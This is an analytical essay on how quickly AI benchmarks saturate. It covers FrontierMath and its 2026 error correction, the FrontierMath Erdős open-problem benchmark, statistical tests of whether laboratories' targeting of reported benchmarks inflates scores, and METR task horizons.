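Google's system had an advantage over earlier models because it had no limit on computation. Epoch AI usually stops a model after a million tokens per problem, and before November 2025 the limit was 100,000. Raising the limit tenfold improved GPT-5's score on Tiers 1 to 3 modestly, from 25% to 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025).

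A score can rise because models solve new problems or because they solve the same ones more reliably. On the lower tiers, reliability had a lot of room to improve. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run but 46% at least once in 32 runs, and all the models together had solved 57% by October 2025. On Tier 4, models had together solved only nine of the 48 problems, so most of the later rise there had to come from problems that no model had solved before, although errors in some of those problems had kept models from solving them.

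The rise from 5% to 48% in ten months equals 0.72 units on the logistic scale. General progress over that time would be 0.46 units on Ho and colleagues' long-run trend and 0.57 on their faster one, or about two-thirds to four-fifths of the rise. Google's unlimited computation could account for some of the rest. Here too, the result depends on the assumed slope, and with a slope of 5 the faster trend would explain the whole rise.

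### What the June 2026 correction changed

When FrontierMath came out, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven, which left 43. Two of these are public, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means that it solved 40 of the 41 private ones. QbitAI reported that the model later solved the last Tier 4 problem still unsolved by any AI system, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

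The correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, so we can't directly compare 48% on the old set with 97.6% on the new one. In the extreme case, if all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were private and impossible to pass, the highest possible score on the old set would have been 29 of 48, or 60%, and Google's system would already have solved 79% of the sound problems in May.

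Some of the errors were probably less serious than that, so the true figure is likely lower than 79%. But the faulty problems did hold scores down, and correcting them all at once made progress over the benchmark's last few months look faster than it was.

Astra's score is another check on leaked answers. Even if all seven removed problems came from the 20 held-out ones, 13 would remain, and Astra missed at most one of them. Unless OpenAI had gained access to more problems since early 2026, its model solved nearly all the problems the company had never been given. FrontierMath therefore fits Akhtar and colleagues' finding that private test data doesn't seem to make benchmarks last longer.

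### Problems that nobody had solved

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark built from open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The answers can't leak because nobody knows them. Bloom runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, and in August 2026 he chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open. He picked those that seemed most interesting and difficult, and included a problem only if a person's solution to it would merit a paper in a leading journal.

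A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It has a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%, with a standard error of 2 points). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The difference is only two problems, but it is unlikely to be luck, because Astra solved one of them in all six of its attempts and the other in all four. A model of equal ability would almost certainly have solved both.

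Astra also solved three more problems when the researchers allowed larger budgets and repeated attempts. One of them, from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that for large enough sets, the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like. That solution cost $405, so it didn't count towards the official score. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

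By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. This total isn't comparable with Astra's score of 3%, because it includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts. But a quarter of the problems were solved within about three months of their selection. None of the models Epoch AI had tested had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, which was before any of the solutions appeared.

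### Training on mathematics in general

A model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem, but developers can still target such problems. Erdős problems had become a popular test of AI by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A developer could prepare for them by training a model on other proofs in Lean. Skill with Lean matters a lot. For example, checking an OpenAI model's 18-page proof of another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

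Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that a solution to an open problem may combine known ideas without adding an important new one. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that models taking First Proof, a test on unpublished research problems, were particularly good at finding obscure references and trying known techniques in new places. Both skills would help on FrontierMath and on open problems, and developers could train models in them without seeing any test items.

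Such training produces real mathematical ability. Adamczewski and Bloom report that at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems in First Proof's second round, although nobody had published the solutions. It is still unclear how far this ability extends beyond mathematics. Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores, described earlier, suggests that a system strong in advanced mathematics isn't necessarily good at operating computers.

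Training on mathematics could raise T in the first section's formula on every mathematics benchmark at once, and new private problems would not reveal this. We could detect it only by comparing mathematics scores with scores on tests in fields the developer had neglected.

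## Benchmarks that laboratories report compared with those they do not

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues compared scores across many fields to test whether models look more capable on benchmarks that laboratories report than on those they do not. The difference was small and could easily be due to chance, but the test would have missed several kinds of targeting.

### Nine reported benchmarks against ten others

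Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, had published a score on it. Of the 41 benchmarks they labelled, 26 qualified.

The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only those from 2024 or later. That left nine reported benchmarks:

- Aider polyglot, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and Cybench, which test programming, terminal work and computer security
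- FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, which test mathematics
- OSWorld, which tests operating a computer
- VideoMME, which tests understanding of video
- LiveBench, which mixes several subjects

They compared these with the ten unreported benchmarks on which the most models had scores.

The plan was to estimate each model's capability, C in the first section's formula, once from each group. But two separate estimates can end up on different scales, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty, for example, leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. The researchers therefore used an anchor, a benchmark that appears in both groups:

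1. They chose one benchmark, such as SWE-bench Verified, and added it to the other group as well.
2. They fitted the formula to each group separately, setting the anchor's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 both times.
3. They calculated how much higher the models' capability was on the reported group, on average.
4. They repeated this with other anchors and averaged the results.

Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues call this a sixth of a year's progress, or two months, which matches their estimated rate of 0.689 units a year since April 2024. At their long-run rate of 0.55 units a year, the difference equals about 2.6 months of progress.

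They then checked how often chance alone would produce such a gap. For each anchor, they randomly split the other benchmarks into two groups of equal size 100 times and measured the gap each time. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so about one random split in five gave a gap at least as large as the real one.

### Why the test is inconclusive

With only 19 benchmarks, the result is imprecise. If the gaps between random groups follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted gaps in one direction or both. The data would then be compatible with no gap, or with one equal to seven to nine months of progress. The conversion to months is also uncertain, because each anchor sets its own scale and Ho and colleagues mention no correction for this when describing the test.

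Reporting a benchmark is also only a rough sign of targeting it. Some unreported benchmarks resemble reported ones. OSUniverse, for instance, tests whether a model can operate a computer, much as OSWorld does. Training for OSWorld probably raises scores on both, and the comparison would not show that shared gain.

A more basic problem is that the formula estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability from the same scores. Suppose targeting adds 0.3 units to every model on every reported benchmark. With a slope of 4, a model that would have scored 50% now scores 77%. Since every model improves, the fit rates those benchmarks as 0.3 units easier and shows no gap in capability. An anchor doesn't help, because its scores are the same in both groups and include any benefit it received from targeting.

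Targeting that grows in proportion to capability would be just as hard to detect, because the fit would give the reported benchmarks a steeper slope. The test can detect only benefits that some models received and other, equally capable models did not, so it would find little if all the laboratories targeted the same benchmarks to a similar extent. A better test would measure difficulty without using AI scores, for example by how long the tasks take people.

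The test also measures the size of the benefit, while the question is how fast benchmarks fall. Even if the whole gap had opened between the start of 2024 and November 2025, when the data end, the benefit would have grown by only 0.06 units a year, about a tenth of the overall rate of progress. Finding out whether it was growing would require separate comparisons for older and newer models.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) checked for contamination by comparing 90 models' scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition with their scores on MATH-500, an older test. Only models released after the competition in February 2025 could have trained on its problems. For the same MATH-500 score, these models did slightly better on AIME 2025 than earlier ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). This check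 can't detect practice on previous years' competitions, which was available to both groups of models.

### Saturation and the age of a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues studied a larger sample of 60 benchmarks for the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who examine how AI systems are evaluated. Their saturation index depends on the best score, s₁, the fifth-best score, s₅, and the number of questions, n:

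SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n]

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the margin of error for the gap between the two scores, and R is the gap divided by SE. When R is small, the index is close to 1. On MATH-500, the top model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The margin of error was 3.4 points, so R was 0.30 and the index was 0.92.

An ordinary margin of error would divide by n instead of √n. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results, but this treats 500 questions as if there were only 22. The last column of the table shows the index recalculated with every question counted in full.

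| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index | Index with all questions counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | Below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Below 0.01 |

The choice hardly affects the ranking of the 60 benchmarks (the two versions correlate at 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category. The finding that 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation therefore depends heavily on the generous margin of error.

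Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, with a high index in 55% of those more than five years old and 43% of those less than two years old. The trend was not statistically significant on its own. When the researchers considered several properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions follows partly from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller margin of error.

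### Exposure or rising capability?

Akhtar and colleagues think a benchmark's age matters because developers keep optimising their models for the same fixed test. They acknowledge in their paper that their analysis doesn't identify the cause, but in their conference slides they state more confidently that "cumulative exposure" drives the convergence of scores.

But models have also had more time to improve since an older benchmark came out. Imagine a benchmark with 500 questions and a slope of 4 that nobody targets. The best model scores 50%, and the fifth-best, which is 0.1 units less capable, scores 40%. The index is 0.64, or moderate. After two years of progress at 0.55 units a year, the best model scores 98.8% and the fifth-best, still 0.1 units less capable, scores 98.2%. The index is now 0.97, or very high, even though the benchmark had no exposure.

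To separate the effect of exposure from that of capability, we need to compare benchmarks of the same age that received different amounts of attention. As noted in the first section, Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between saturation and either citations or appearances in developers' reports once they controlled for age. These results give the exposure explanation little support. However, because the study covered only about 60 benchmarks, the true correlation for citations could be between roughly zero and 0.45.

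The index also describes a benchmark at a single moment. Two three-year-old benchmarks can have the same value today even if one saturated within months and the other took almost the whole three years. Data on when each benchmark saturated would be better evidence of whether attention makes benchmarks saturate sooner.

Six tests on the same Hugging Face leaderboard allow a better comparison because they had similar publicity. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of training compute. On four of the six tests, this limit hardly moved between mid-2024 and March 2025. The old limits still mostly held when the researchers tested another 2,400 open models released up to March 2026. The main exception was MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, where the limit kept rising.

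So publicity alone was not enough to keep raising scores at the same compute. Developers had probably trained some of the models on multiple-choice questions before mid-2024, which would fit the earlier finding that such training eventually stops helping. Scores rose more in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, over the whole period they studied, the best score within reach of a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Better reasoning methods and more training on mathematics problems could both explain the difference.

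### Why scores rise together

The main result of Epoch AI's principal component analysis was that benchmarks in very different subjects tend to improve at the same time. One weighted sum of scores captured about half of the variation between models. If scores rose mainly because of laboratories' attention, we would expect the benchmarks they ignore to contribute less to this sum than the ones they report.

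More effort doesn't seem to make benchmarks fall faster. Epoch AI's analysis lists the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights. Ho and colleagues label five of these as unreported by laboratories, including SimpleBench, which asks trick questions about everyday situations, and Balrog, which uses games. The five have an average weight of 0.25, compared with 0.26 for the other seven. This comparison leaves out benchmarks with small weights. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which can make benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

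Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the pattern. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on all kinds of tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own training, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all the training. Early language models, which learned many language tasks just by predicting the next word of ordinary web text, are an example of the deep world, while the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which could do nothing else, is an example of the contingent one.

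The analysis can't show which explanation is correct. Suppose one team at a laboratory raises its models' mathematics scores by ten points a year while another team, working separately, raises their programming scores by the same amount. The two scores will be almost perfectly correlated across the laboratory's models, even though neither team's work improved the other's score.

The second, much weaker component, on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out, somewhat supports the contingent view. Ho and colleagues found something similar when they compared actual scores with their formula's predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Targeting by individual developers would produce this kind of difference.

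However, three of the four benchmarks on which Claude's advantage was clearest were The Agent Company, OSUniverse and the Factorio Learning Environment, and none of the eight laboratories had reported a score on any of them. Anthropic's training therefore seems to have improved Claude at a whole kind of work, not just on the benchmarks Anthropic reported.

The effect of training compute supports the deep view. Ho and colleagues examined three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within each generation differ in size but share training methods and data, so differences in targeting should be small. On average, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 units of capability, or more than eight months of progress at the long-run rate. More compute can evidently improve results on many tests without separate work on each. In Zhang and colleagues' component analysis of their six tests, the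 first three components accounted for about 95% of the variation, and only the first clearly rose with compute.

Both descriptions are most likely partly right. Larger models improve broadly, and developers add further gains in the kinds of work they choose to train for. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data, to see whether its scores follow the general component. But nobody outside the laboratories knows what a model saw in training, so outsiders can't tell which benchmarks would be unusual for it.

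### Did broader measures speed up too?

Progress seems to have sped up on measures that combine many tests as well as on the headline benchmarks. If it had sped up only on the headline benchmarks, targeting would be the natural explanation. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts 39 benchmarks on a single scale, using the method of Ho and colleagues. As the first section described, Ho and colleagues found that the best models' progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, though the risk of a false alarm was high.

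The evidence for the finding is inconclusive. The researchers estimated the date of the change from the data rather than choosing a convenient one. Progress became 1.95 times as fast, just short of the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the factor was about 1.7. In simulations without acceleration, the false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the conditions.

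The estimated change came a few months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a new record on the scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A new method that helps with many tasks could plausibly speed up general progress. It could also have made targeting benchmarks more effective, because reinforcement learning works best on problems that a computer can check, and many benchmarks consist of such problems.

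The index can't rule this out because it is partly built from targeted benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the estimated rate of progress was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases, so the trend doesn't depend on any single benchmark. But laboratories had reported scores on most of the benchmarks, so a random selection will usually contain many of those.

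An index rebuilt from unreported benchmarks alone would probably not give a reliable estimate of how fast progress was before the apparent change in speed. Nearly all of those benchmarks came out in October 2024 or later, after the change, and models from 2023 would probably score too low on most of them.

The contribution of compute roughly limits how much of the index's growth could come from targeting. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods and data would have added about 0.30 units a year even if training compute had stayed the same. This figure would include any gains from practice for benchmarks. The other 0.25 units, nearly half of the long-run trend, came from using more compute, so targeting can't easily explain them. But the estimate is very uncertain: the gain at fixed compute could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, in which case compute would account for between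 about four-fifths and a tenth of the trend.

### Task horizons and real work

METR's task horizons are a useful check because they measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. A model's horizon is the task length, in human time, that it can complete at a chosen success rate. If every model gets better at METR's tasks, the tasks still take people just as long, so the improvement can't be mistaken for a drop in difficulty.

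These horizons also suggest faster progress. METR's researchers found that the time they took to double may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, a speed-up of 1.75 times. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale predicts the horizons well:

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Fitted to about 60% of METR's models, this formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon among the rest. Single benchmarks explained a median of 62%. SWE-bench Verified, which developers targeted heavily, gave worse predictions than assuming the average horizon for every model, though few models had both a SWE-bench Verified score and a METR time horizon.

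By this formula, the change in progress on the capability scale corresponds to a fall in the doubling time from 6.4 months to 3.3, close to METR's figures. The agreement is reassuring because METR's tasks are not among the 38 benchmarks behind the scale. But they are mostly software tasks, and developers have put a lot of effort into training their models for long programming jobs. A rise in T for programming as a whole would lengthen METR's horizons too.

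The best check would be progress on work that nobody has turned into a test, but the evidence there is mixed. Naam's reading of OpenAI's internal data suggests that real work improved more slowly than benchmark scores, as does METR's study of how software maintainers judged code patches, though more tentatively. In mathematics, by contrast, people and AI systems solved a quarter of a set of 68 open Erdős problems within about three months of its selection.

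These results don't measure the acceleration of 2024, since the studies cover different periods and none compares progress before and after that date. They suggest that progress on real work is uneven. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train models on huge numbers of them. Checking automatically whether a maintainer would accept a patch is much harder. If that explains the uneven progress, benchmarks with automatic scoring will tend to fall faster than AI improves at other work, even when developers aren't aiming at any particular benchmark.
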